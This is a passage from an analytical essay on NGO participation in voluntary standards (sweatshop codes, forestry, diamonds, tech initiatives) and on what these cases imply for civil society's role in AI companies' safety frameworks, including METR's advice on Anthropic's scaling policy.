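EDF's later statements about McDonald's were warm. On the tenth anniversary, the two announced more waste reduction and a plan to set targets for energy use, starting with a cut of at least 10% in restaurants. They celebrated again on the twentieth. A joint press release is unlikely to contain criticism, and EDF may have had little to criticise on packaging because McDonald's had done much of what it wanted. We therefore can't tell from this case whether EDF was satisfied or had become reluctant to complain.

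The newspaper column objected instead that neither the public nor EDF's own 200,000 members could follow the negotiations, and that few consumers knew whether paper was better than plastic. A dispute in court or at a government hearing would have been slower and messier, but people could have heard the arguments. On this view, EDF might have stayed fully independent of McDonald's and still deprived the public of a debate.

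Conservation International, which has worked with Starbucks since the late 1990s, is the clearest example of self-review. It helped to develop C.A.F.E. Practices, the standard that Starbucks uses to buy coffee, received funding from Starbucks, and then evaluated the programme's results. Its evaluations were largely favourable and relied heavily on data from the programme's own inspections, so any problem the inspectors missed could easily be missing from the evaluations too.

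Other groups have been much harsher. Odziemkowska notes that in 2002, before the standard existed in its present form, the Organic Consumers Association was already dismissing Starbucks' work with groups like Conservation International as "greenwash". In 2024 the National Consumers League, an American consumer group, sued Starbucks for describing its coffee as ethically sourced despite reports of labour abuses on farms that supplied the company. Starbucks rejected the allegations.

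The contrast between the partner and the outsiders fits the claim that partners soften their criticism, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Conservation International mainly works on forests and wildlife, while the lawsuit was about workers. An environmental group might overlook bad labour conditions because it lacks expertise in them, whether or not the company pays it. A fairer test would compare how it judges Starbucks' effect on forests with how it judges the same effect by a coffee company that is not a partner.

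Greenpeace's dealings with Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), one of the world's largest paper companies, come closer to such a test, because the reported conduct changed while the partner stayed the same. Greenpeace had campaigned for years against APP's clearing of Indonesian rainforest and had pressured the company's customers, including the toy maker Mattel. In February 2013 APP promised to stop clearing natural forest. Greenpeace suspended its campaign but kept monitoring the company, and published a review of its progress later that year.

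In May 2018 Greenpeace ended its engagement with APP. It said its maps showed that almost 8,000 hectares of forest and peatland had been cleared since 2013 in two concessions linked to APP or its parent group, Sinar Mas. APP disputed the links. Greenpeace's public criticism fell when APP made a promise and returned when Greenpeace believed APP had broken it, which looks more like persuasion than capture. However, some of the clearing had gone on for years by then, and it is hard to know whether Greenpeace would have found or publicised it sooner if it had still been campaigning.

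WWF helped to create the MSC and has publicly criticised certificates awarded under the scheme without leaving it. When an auditor recommended the first MSC certificate for a bluefin tuna fishery, run by a Japanese company in the Atlantic, WWF formally objected that it was too early to be confident the stock had recovered. An independent adjudicator dismissed the objection in 2020, and the fishery got its certificate.

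WWF's objection challenged an auditor's decision rather than the standard itself, but this doesn't show that WWF finds its own work hard to fault, because complaints about the standard have to go to the MSC's regular reviews. WWF's submissions to those reviews would be better evidence, especially if compared with those of conservation groups that had no part in founding the scheme.

Financial independence went with stronger criticism in three of the four cases. Greenpeace and WWF did not depend on money from the bodies they criticised, while Conservation International took Starbucks' money and was the mildest judge. EDF is the exception, since it took no payment from McDonald's and still had little but praise for the partnership. McDonald's had also, more visibly than any other partner, done what the group asked.

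## What happens when civil society walks out?

A company that values its association with an NGO may accept a stricter rule to avoid a public resignation. But once the NGO resigns, it loses that leverage, along with its vote on the next revision and its early knowledge of the company's plans.

The threat to leave is weaker if the company can easily replace the group. Suppose an NGO's support is worth $10 million a year to a clothing company. The company should then accept rules costing up to $10 million a year to keep that support. But if a more moderate group would lend its name without asking for those rules, and its support is worth $8 million a year, losing the NGO costs the company only $2 million a year.

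Companies can also threaten to leave, and a voluntary scheme is useless without them. In the talks that produced one of the best-known American anti-sweatshop schemes, the companies made that threat before the unions walked out.

### The unions and the sweatshop code

In 1996 the Clinton administration began bringing clothing companies, unions and human rights, consumer and religious groups together in the Apparel Industry Partnership. Anner (2012) reports in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* that the unions and several NGOs wanted a living wage, public factory locations and monitors free of company influence. They also wanted to warn governments of possible consequences for repressing unions. The companies threatened to leave over this last proposal, and it never became part of the scheme.

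Official negotiations stalled in the spring of 1998. According to United Methodist News Service's *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998), nine of the 18 members then reached a deal informally, without UNITE, the largest clothing workers' union. They announced it on 3 November, and UNITE withdrew the next day. Its statement, quoted in Multinational Monitor's *Sweating a Labor Rights Deal* (1998), said the deal had several "fatal flaws": it made no meaningful progress towards a living wage, did too little for workers in countries that deny the right to organise, and let companies choose which factories to inspect, as well as choose and pay the monitors.

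The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), which represents religious investors, refused to sign the agreement for similar reasons. Two weeks later, it still considered itself a member of the partnership and hoped to strengthen the agreement. The department store workers' union also rejected the agreement but did not rule out joining later.

In *Two more unions reject agreement*, Greenhouse (1998) reported the companies' reply from Roberta Karp of Liz Claiborne, who co-chaired the partnership. She said the effort would go ahead and pointed out that the unions had taken part in the talks: "Their imprimatur is on the code and the monitoring principles." The companies could still cite UNITE's two years of participation after it left.

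The companies and the remaining groups set up the Fair Labor Association (FLA) in 1999. By mid-2002 its own staff were arranging unannounced audits of randomly selected factories and publishing the results, according to its *2009 Annual Report* (2010). That dealt with the complaint that companies would choose which factories to inspect. But the FLA audited only about 3% of its members' factories each year, by Anner's estimate, whereas the 1998 plan had called for 10%. It also left the factories' names out of the audits it published.

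The unions did not get the living wage they wanted. A comparison of codes in the National Research Council's *Monitoring International Labor Standards* (2004) shows that the FLA still required only the local minimum wage or the prevailing industry wage, whichever was higher.

### A rival with no companies on its board

In 2000 students, labour groups and universities founded the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) as a competitor to the FLA. Universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, so they can set conditions on how the companies make the clothes. The WRC has no industry representatives on its board (Carroll and Chang 2008, *Monitoring Factories Around the Globe*). It investigates workers' complaints and publishes its findings, including the factories' names. Its code, unlike the FLA's, requires a living wage.

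Anner compared the violations that the two bodies found. He coded all 805 factory audits that the FLA conducted from 2002 to 2010, which recorded 14,401 violations, or about 18 per factory. Health and safety accounted for 40% of them, and wages, benefits and working hours for another 31%. Only 5% concerned workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. The WRC was six times as likely as the FLA to find violations of these rights.

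Anner argues that companies gain legitimacy from fixing blocked fire exits and unpaid overtime, but lose control over their suppliers if workers have strong unions. A scheme that depends on companies for its money and board members will therefore look harder for safety and pay problems than for violations of union rights.

But the sixfold difference is weak evidence for this, because the WRC carried out only 56 inspections and works from complaints. Investigators who visit a factory because workers say the manager fired a union organiser are bound to find more violations of union rights than auditors who visit factories at random. The FLA also investigated 19 complaints from outsiders, and 32% of the violations it found in those cases concerned union rights. By Anner's calculation, these investigations were more than nine times as likely as the FLA's ordinary audits to document such violations.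 Starting from complaints could therefore explain the whole difference between the two bodies.

Anner has better evidence that the ordinary audits missed violations. Two independent expert rankings of labour rights by country correlated at 0.63 with each other (1 would be perfect agreement), but at only 0.16 and 0.31 with the FLA's results. Both rankings placed Guatemala among the worst countries, yet the FLA's auditors recorded no violations of union rights there in nine years. The factories they visited may have been better than average, but probably not by enough to explain that result.

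Factories were also less likely to correct the union-rights violations that auditors did find. By the FLA's own count, they fully or partly corrected 38.5% of them from 2007 to 2010, compared with an average of about 72% for other violations.

Anner thinks the unions' departure removed a major counterweight to the companies. That may be true, but the companies had defeated the unions' proposal on repressive governments before the unions left. The FLA's original rules required a supermajority to change the code, so union representatives on the board might have been able to stop it from getting weaker but not to make it stricter.

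### Diamonds and timber

Global Witness, which campaigns against abuses linked to natural resources, exposed the trade in "blood diamonds" in 1998. It then helped create the Kimberley Process, a government-run certification scheme meant to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars. Global Witness became an official observer when the scheme began in 2003.

In June 2011 Global Witness (2011) and other NGOs walked out of a Kimberley meeting in Kinshasa over its failure to address human rights abuses. The scheme still went on to authorise exports by two companies from the Marange fields in Zimbabwe, where the army had killed around 200 miners after seizing the area in 2008. Global Witness resigned in December, saying that the scheme had also failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela, and that most of the governments running it had no interest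 in reform.

The president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, expressed regret but said the scheme had made the trade "more transparent and accountable", according to DW's *Protest against blood diamonds*. About a decade later, Global Witness complained in its review *Kimberley Process* that the scheme still covered only rough diamonds, not cut and polished ones. Global Witness probably never had much leverage, because exporters needed a Kimberley certificate to sell to the participating countries whether or not NGOs approved.

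Greenpeace's departure from the FSC was less complete. On 26 March, two months before it ended its engagement with Asia Pulp & Paper, Greenpeace International (2018) announced that it would not renew its membership of the FSC, which it had helped to found. It no longer trusted the FSC to protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak governance. It called on the FSC and other schemes to publish maps of certified areas and full assessment reports so that outsiders could check them. But it let its national offices remain members, and it still encouraged companies that needed new wood to buy wood with the FSC's strictest label after doing further checks themselves.

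FSC (2018) replied the same day that Greenpeace's departure would not affect the balance between its chambers or the quality of its standards, because other international environmental groups remained. It also credited Greenpeace with helping to strengthen its protection of intact forest landscapes. According to *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018), FSC said that few organisations could match its transparency. This claim did not answer Greenpeace's specific request for maps and reports.

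### Leaving technology companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) when it was formed in 2008. Through the GNI, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies worked with NGOs, investors and academics to protect privacy and free expression, and underwent assessments of how well they did so. In 2013 leaked documents revealed the extent of surveillance by America's National Security Agency. EFF resigned on 10 October, saying that companies could not talk about the secret orders they received (EFF, 2013). It no longer felt able to sign joint statements about the security of the companies' products, and doubted that even an independent audit would uncover what the government had made them hide.

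EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and gave GNI some of the credit for their greater awareness of censorship and surveillance. Threatening to leave would have achieved little, because the companies weren't free to give EFF the information it needed. Six weeks after EFF resigned, GNI signed an open letter asking Congress to reform surveillance, as it announced in *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013). In January 2014 it published assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. EFF's resignation may have added some pressure, but GNI had already asked the government for more transparency, and the assessments were under way before EFF left.

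Access Now, another digital rights group, spent about a year in the Partnership on AI, a forum for AI companies, researchers and civil society. In its October 2020 resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and recognised that a forum with such divided members would not support one. Access Now didn't set conditions for returning. It had apparently concluded that its time was better spent elsewhere, as more governments were becoming open to bans.

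The members of Axon's AI ethics board had a more specific complaint. Axon makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment. In spring 2022 its board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, shortly after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. Nine members resigned four days later.

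In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members said they had previously influenced Axon, which had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media. Serving on the board had also given them "an unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making, which they gave up by resigning.

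Axon paused the drone project, but it is hard to know how much the resignations contributed. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the company was already withdrawing the plan when the nine resigned. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that its chief executive had said only days earlier that he was pressing ahead. He may have changed his mind because of the public outcry, the prospect of losing most of the board, or both. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon bought a military drone maker in 2023. This doesn't mean that Axon revived the Taser drone, but the nine were no longer on the board to see its plans for the new business.

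### Does leaving discredit a scheme or change its rules?

| Who left | What they left | Main objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITE, other unions and ICCR, 1998 | Talks that led to the FLA | No living wage; weak monitoring | FLA staff arranged random audits by 2002; still no living wage in 2004 |
| Global Witness, 2011 | Kimberley Process | Failure to act on abuses and rule-breaking | Still covered only rough diamonds about a decade later |
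| EFF, 2013 | Global Network Initiative | Companies could not discuss secret orders | GNI backed surveillance reform and published assessments |
| Greenpeace International, 2018 | FSC | Uneven protection; poor transparency | FSC said its standards were unaffected; some national offices stayed |
| Access Now, 2020 | Partnership on AI | No visible change in companies | Access Now focused its efforts elsewhere |
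| Nine board members, 2022 | Axon's AI ethics board | Taser drones announced against advice | Axon paused the drone, then bought a drone maker in 2023 |

In at least two cases, a walkout didn't keep new participants away, which suggests it didn't badly damage the scheme's credibility. More than 100 universities and colleges joined the FLA in 1999, the year after the unions rejected it. Two more members left GNI in 2016, including the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which published *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016). That same week, GNI announced that seven telecoms companies had joined as observers.

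Membership doesn't measure credibility, though, since a company might find a scheme more attractive once its toughest critics have gone. A better test would be to survey shoppers or professional buyers before and after a departure. For now, it seems that schemes can lose a prominent member and keep growing, but the departure can help other critics make their case. Earthsight's *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform*, a later open letter from NGOs, attributes the departures of Greenpeace and another group, Fern, to the timber industry drowning out environmental voices.

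The FLA offers the best evidence that leaving can change the rules, since it later fixed part of what UNITE and ICCR had complained about. Auret van Heerden, then its president, credited the 2002 agreement on monitoring largely to talks inside the FLA, a "safe space" where companies and NGOs could negotiate without questioning each other's motives. That may be right, but the FLA also had a new competitor in the WRC, which universities could now join. The FLA increased universities' seats on its board from one to three in 2001 and to six in 2007.

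The unions' departure differed from most of the others because it led to an alternative that important customers could use. Global Witness had no rival diamond certificate, and Greenpeace told buyers that the FSC was still worth using. Leaving may therefore change rules mainly when customers can leave too. But the evidence for this is largely one case, and even there the customers' pressure won the unions better monitoring but not a living wage.

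### Had they been holding back?

After leaving, these groups had no access left to lose, but none of the six departures immediately revealed serious misconduct that the group had been hiding. Global Witness had protested publicly for months before it resigned. Axon's board members disclosed their 8–4 vote, but they had already begun preparing a public report on the drone proposal. EFF's problem was that the companies couldn't share enough information with it.

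This is weak evidence against the softening claim. GNI's internal discussions, for example, were confidential, and a former member might still feel bound to keep them secret. More importantly, a group that has lost its independence is unlikely to resign on principle, so the groups that leave are probably among the least captured.

### The members who stayed

The International Labor Rights Fund, which took part in the same talks as UNITE, narrowly voted to support the FLA, though union representatives on its board voted against. In its December statement, the International Labor Rights Fund (1998) said it wanted someone to represent a pro-labour view inside the new body, and it welcomed outside scrutiny. Its director, Pharis Harvey, later chaired the FLA's monitoring committee, so staying gave him a direct role in the area where the FLA improved most.

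Greenpeace Canada stayed in the FSC's Canadian branch, partly because it was a place to settle disputes over Indigenous peoples' rights and logging in caribou habitat. The case for staying in the Kimberley Process was that nothing better existed. Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* called Global Witness's criticism "99% accurate" but argued that the scheme had real powers and could still be made to work.

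Staying doesn't guarantee much influence. Anner considers the NGOs the weakest of the three groups on the FLA's board, because they had no wider membership and did not directly represent workers. The case of Russell Athletic, an FLA member, shows what they could do with outside help. In October 2008 Russell announced that it would close a factory in Honduras where a union was negotiating with management. The FLA's auditors found no tangible evidence of hostility to the union. A consultant from the International Labour Organization then concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure, and criticised the auditors for interviewing workers in groups inside the factory. The FLA still accepted Russell's explanation that it was closing the factory mainly for business reasons.

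Student campaigners then persuaded about 110 universities to end their contracts with Russell or let them lapse. Meanwhile Lynda Yanz, a labour rights campaigner who had joined the FLA's board in October 2009, pressured the FLA from inside. The FLA reversed its finding and placed Russell under review, and Russell reopened the factory and recognised the union. The boycott probably mattered more, because it cost Russell money, but Yanz could press for the review from a seat that the unions had given up eleven years earlier.

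## For whom does participation make the rules legitimate?

Whether an NGO's participation makes a rule legitimate depends partly on whose acceptance counts. After the unions left, the NGOs on the Fair Labor Association's board campaigned for garment workers but did not directly represent them. A university that disliked the association's rules could join the Worker Rights Consortium instead, but a seamstress in Honduras, whose working day the rules covered, had no such choice.

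### How a private rule gains acceptance

*Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) defines political legitimacy as a community's acceptance of shared rule as appropriate and justified. Certification schemes need this acceptance more than governments do because they can't force anyone to obey. If a timber company would leave the FSC after any vote that cost it money, the FSC has no authority over it.

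The full article, reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011), draws on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry, and describes three phases through which a scheme may gain authority. In the first phase, companies that already come close to the standard join because the label costs them little and sets them apart from competitors. NGOs support the scheme because it serves their goals. The members get on well, but there are few of them and they have little to change.

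In the second phase, the scheme tries to recruit companies that would have to change more. Those companies want easier rules, while the NGOs have seen the first members comply and want stricter ones. If both sides only calculated their own advantage, they would split into rival schemes, as often happens, but they may also learn from each other. For example, most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying plantations, then accepted that fast-growing plantations could reduce demand for wood from other forests.

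In the third phase, companies and NGOs still fight over the rules within the scheme, but they no longer reconsider their membership after each defeat. Nearly every company in the industry belongs, so the scheme can tighten its rules without putting its members at a disadvantage. Bernstein and Cashore found no scheme that had fully reached this phase. Greenpeace International's departure from the FSC eleven years later suggests the FSC still hadn't reached it. AI safety frameworks have hardly entered the first phase, since each company writes rules only for itself.

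### Fair process or good results?

People may accept a rule because they had a fair say in it, which political scientists call input legitimacy, or because it works, which they call output legitimacy. A rule for cleaning up a river has input legitimacy if a committee consulted every farmer along the river, even if the rule fails, and output legitimacy if it succeeds, even if three hydrologists wrote it in private.

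Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that different audiences give different weights to procedures, outcomes and fairness. He cites Ian Hurd's study of how the UN Security Council won acceptance in 1945, which found that deliberative procedures mattered most, especially to small states. Hurd warned, however, that the three factors were hard to separate in practice. Bernstein also observes that private schemes for social and environmental problems face much stricter democratic demands than government-led bodies.

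Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, gives two reasons why people ask more of a timber label than of a treaty. Nobody had asked the founders of certification schemes to make rules for everyone else, so they had to explain what gave them the right. They also couldn't rely on results, which were often modest or unknown. If a scheme can't show that it slows deforestation, critics can call it a cover for business as usual. The early schemes therefore stressed that they had included everyone affected. Later schemes that worked on problems already covered by international rules put less emphasis on inclusion and more on their contribution to goals that governments had already agreed on.

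Even people involved in certification schemes disagree about how well they work. *Stakeholder Perceptions of the Environmental Effectiveness of Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* (Okereke and Stacewicz, 2018) reports interviews with 82 people involved in schemes for palm oil, soy, cotton and timber. They were asked whether the schemes had reduced the use of farm chemicals and conserved habitats, and their answers were scored from −100 (significantly negative) to +100 (significantly positive). No answer received a negative score. Retailers and manufacturers, based in Europe and the United States, were the most confident that the schemes worked, and NGOs were the least.

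Okereke and Stacewicz suggest that retailers and manufacturers need to trust the label because they know less about conditions on distant farms than NGOs, which often have contacts nearby. Companies may also compare a scheme with having no scheme, while NGOs compare it with what they think it should achieve. The schemes' own staff were cautious, and one from the soy scheme admitted, "we are unable to measure whether there has been an effective reduction" in farm chemicals.

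All 82 interviewees helped to set or carry out the standards. They included growers, but the study had no separate group for plantation workers or neighbouring villagers, so it can't show whether those people accepted the rules. *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte, 2019) reviewed 293 articles and found little explanation of how people can resolve disputes when they judge a scheme's impact by different moral criteria.

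### Who had a seat, and who could use it?

Many schemes say they exist to help farmers, artisans and workers. *Who Governs Socially-Oriented Voluntary Sustainability Standards?* (Bennett, 2017) examined the constitutions of 33 standard-setters to see whether these people had any control. Two thirds of the constitutions did not even imply an intention to include them. At most a quarter guaranteed them seats or votes, and 18% gave them a veto.

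A scheme's constitution shows only formal rights, so some schemes may have listened to producers without promising to. But the schemes in Bennett's study had social aims, which makes the omission of producers more surprising. Even Fairtrade International, which is committed to empowering producers, has at times excluded them from its highest governing bodies, according to *Governance, legitimacy, and stakeholder balance*.

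A later review by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2023) was more encouraging. Half of the standard-setters it examined reserved seats for producers on their board or stakeholder council. Producers with seats often had votes but rarely a veto. The two reviews may not cover the same organisations, so the higher figure doesn't prove that schemes became more inclusive.

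A seat may also be of little use if the other participants don't listen. *Making “minority voices” heard in transnational roundtables* (Cheyns 2014) examines how small farmers and local communities fared in the RSPO, the palm oil scheme. Some participants treated them as subordinates of company managers instead of as equal negotiating partners. The style of debate also put them at a disadvantage because it rewarded expertise, global knowledge, strategy and detachment, whereas the villagers had come to defend their own lives and complain of injustice.

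Local NGOs helped by preparing people to speak in public and by making room for other kinds of debate. Cheyns found a gap between these local voices and the international participants, including international NGOs. A European environmental group could therefore participate fully in the RSPO without making it easier for a displaced farmer to be heard.

The RSPO's seven membership categories cover growers, processors and traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, environmental NGOs and social NGOs, but none is specifically for workers or local communities. According to an undated study on the RSPO's own website, poorer people with small, under-resourced institutions can rarely take part continuously, and apart from a task force on smallholders, the RSPO had not found effective ways to keep workers, women, local communities and Indigenous peoples involved.

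### Borrowed credibility

An NGO's name can make a weak rule look strong even if nobody lies about what the NGO did. Suppose that half of all companies' draft policies are strict, and that an NGO agrees to work on 80% of the strict drafts companies offer it and 40% of the weak ones. A reader who sees its name on a policy can reasonably raise the chance that the policy is strict from 50% to 67%. If the NGO instead helps every company that asks, the chance stays at 50%, but a reader who wrongly assumes that the NGO is selective will still think it is 67%.

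Companies value having civil society groups' names attached to their rules. Roberta Karp of Liz Claiborne cited the unions' "imprimatur" on the sweatshop code even after the unions had rejected the deal. Bernstein and Cashore report that schemes started by industry often recruit "business-friendly" groups to gain credibility.

Recruiting a name is not always enough to make a scheme legitimate. The American Forest and Paper Association tried to keep as much authority as it could over the Sustainable Forestry Initiative by creating an outside advisory committee. The committee did not meet market expectations of a proper scheme, so the association set up an independent board with several interest groups and gave it control over the rules. The Marine Stewardship Council likewise changed its governance in 2001, after complaints of a "democratic deficit" and limited support from environmental and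 social groups, which Bernstein and Cashore link to Unilever's dominance in the council's early years.

The case for taking part anyway is that companies would otherwise write the rules alone. Even when anyone could comment, industry wrote about two thirds of the attributable comments in van der Ven's study. Bernstein and Cashore add that even business-friendly groups try to change minds from the inside and pass information to more critical activists, which makes false claims harder to sustain. An NGO can therefore improve a rule that it had no mandate to write. That is a good reason to take part, but it doesn't mean that the people affected have agreed to the rule.

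### Who speaks for the public on AI?

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the US Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted independent audits to be mandatory and states to keep the power to pass stricter laws. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

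Safety policies would still need technical advice under such a law, but elected politicians would be responsible for choosing the rules. The alternative is a voluntary commitment. Caio Machado of The Future Society, a civil society organisation that works on AI governance, says in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that a company can change such a commitment again later, that no independent body can penalise the company for breaking it, and that competitors have promised nothing.

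In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four other open letters on AI from the same year. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of them, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies | US government help to buy time and strengthen oversight |
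| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators, September | More than 200 evaluators, academics and civil society representatives | Enforced conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| Trust Needs Evidence, October | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and government representatives | Independent evaluation using shared standards |
| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance, October | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Inclusive oversight based on human rights |

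All four letters responded to the speed of AI development and called for independent oversight. But the organisers worked separately and relatively few people signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier sees as a serious lack of coordination. Company employees supplied roughly three quarters of the signatures. The human rights letter focused most on existing social and economic inequalities. It also argued that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts have developed the framework together.

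Separate letters aren't necessarily a problem, because people who want different things should be able to say so. They make it harder for a company to claim that it has consulted "civil society" after talking to only one part of it.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, thinks the public is left out altogether, because a handful of executives and officials decide in private meetings. In September the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a body to coordinate testing and incident reports, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that, unlike the stockbrokers' body, it does not answer to a government regulator. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press similarly complained that American AI governance had "no treaty, no charter,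 and no vote".

Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Such polls show broad support for stricter rules, but no one can use them to decide where to set a threshold for biological weapons. They also suggest that an organisation can agree with most of the public without having authority to speak for it.

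### Have a few specialists taken everyone's place?

A narrower objection to the safety frameworks is that a few organisations focused on catastrophic risk have stood in for all of civil society. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children. An organisation that works on those problems might reasonably ask why METR's advice should count as civil society's contribution.

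However, the choice of subject may have determined who gave advice. A company writing a policy on catastrophes would naturally consult people who study them, and it can deal with discrimination in other policies. The Marine Stewardship Council's standard was similarly weak on human rights, perhaps because its founders mainly wanted to protect the oceans. In both cases, people left out of choosing the problem had little chance to influence the rules.

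The Senate letter is some evidence against the objection, because groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Fear of catastrophe is evidently not confined to specialists. Yet the letter treats catastrophic risk as the main reason to act, and lists extra protections for children using chatbots among the measures that deserve attention beyond its minimum demands. No trade union signed it. The broader groups may share the specialists' priorities, or may have accepted them for the sake of a joint letter.

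The specialists can also reply that few others could do the work. A consumer group would have struggled to run the tests behind METR's May review. Including more organisations in a technical discussion doesn't help much if most of them can't judge the company's evidence. This is a strong argument for including METR but a weaker one for excluding others, because some of the choices in a safety policy aren't technical.

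### What an adviser can and can't supply

OpenAI's policy on reporting dangerous users to the police shows the difference. Its systems flagged the account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. Staff banned the account but did not tell the police, and months later she killed eight people. OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a report at the time but would under its revised criteria.

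As an invented example, suppose ten of the company's users are dangerous. With a low threshold, the company would report 1,000 people to the police, including nine of the ten. With a high threshold, it would report 100, including six. Technical experts can estimate these numbers and perhaps design a better test, but they have no special authority to decide whether finding three more dangerous people justifies handing over the private conversations of 897 more harmless ones. In the CIVICUS Lens interview, Machado also warns of bias, since some systems for detecting hate speech disproportionately flag African American English. The people most likely to be wrongly reported might therefore weigh false reports against missed threats differently from everyone else.

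Thresholds for catastrophic risk involve the same two kinds of question. An evaluator can investigate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how well the safeguards work. But everyone who would bear the risk or enjoy the benefit should have a say in how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research.

Technical expertise is the ability to answer the first kind of question. Representation means having standing to speak for the people affected, ideally because they chose you and can replace you. By that test, many campaign groups aren't representative, though unions usually are. An organisation that advises an AI company on its framework mainly supplies expertise. METR knew how to test models when it advised Anthropic in 2023, but the people affected by the policy had not appointed it to negotiate for them.

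Dingwerth argues that an NGO doesn't need much of a democratic mandate to campaign or monitor compliance, but that it is fair to expect one when it makes rules for others. An NGO that advises a company falls between these roles, because it influences the rules but the company makes the final decision. The closer the NGO comes to co-writing the rules, the stronger the case for asking whom it represents.

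An AI company can't easily avoid that question by pointing to results. If no catastrophe happens for five years, the safety framework may have prevented one, or the models may not have been dangerous enough to cause one. The early certification schemes also struggled to show what they had achieved, and relied on claims of inclusion instead. Technical advisers can't provide that inclusion. If Congress decided how much risk was acceptable, as the Senate letter's signatories would presumably prefer, an adviser could focus on whether a company's safeguards met the requirement, and would need only to be competent and honest.

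## Who has advised AI companies on their frameworks, and did the frameworks become stricter?

It is easy to document that METR has influenced AI safety frameworks, but hard to measure how much. In September 2023, a week after Anthropic adopted its first framework, METR (then ARC Evals) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a general account of what such a policy should contain. In it, METR said it had been "consulting with several parties" and pointed to public statements by a California state senator, Britain's technology secretary and Anthropic.

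METR wanted a company's policy to cover five things: which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to keep building stronger models, what protections the company needs, how it will test for early warnings, whether it is prepared to pause if the protections aren't ready in time, and how outsiders can tell whether it is keeping its word. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the company would have to block that use and stop anyone from stealing the model. It shouldn't deploy the model, even internally, until it could block the use, and it should avoid developing more models with that ability until it could prevent theft.

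METR credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Painter is now METR's president. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic about a year after the company adopted its first policy, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3, which removed the promise to pause that he had helped to design. Karnofsky (2026) confirms in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 "to develop and pitch the basic idea" and on proposals for specific commitments.

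None of this proves that METR wrote any particular sentence of Anthropic's policy, and neither would similar wording, because the two documents came out a week apart, after the organisations had been talking. The requirement most recognisably METR's probably did come from its work. METR was studying whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Anthropic's first policy treated this ability as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, 13 months later, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing, because it had decided that the level it first chose didn't call for those safeguards.

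METR's advice has since become harder to trace, because METR's *Published company policies* links to two example drafts from which a company could copy whole paragraphs without speaking to METR. One of the drafts is for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the original policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, which it called AI Safety Levels. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. That structure lasted until version 2.2, but Anthropic changed many other commitments over the same period. The table compares four of them.

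| Commitment | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 (2023–2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Less binding |
| Testing | At first every three months with tests chosen in advance; from 2024 every six months with more freedom over methods | Risk report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company | Less prescriptive, but broader |
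| Protection against insiders | From May 2025, the required security level excluded all sophisticated insiders | Monitoring of staff and models; full protection is only a recommendation to the industry | Mixed |
| Outside review | From 2024, expert input on assessments | Published review of the whole report in some circumstances | Stricter |

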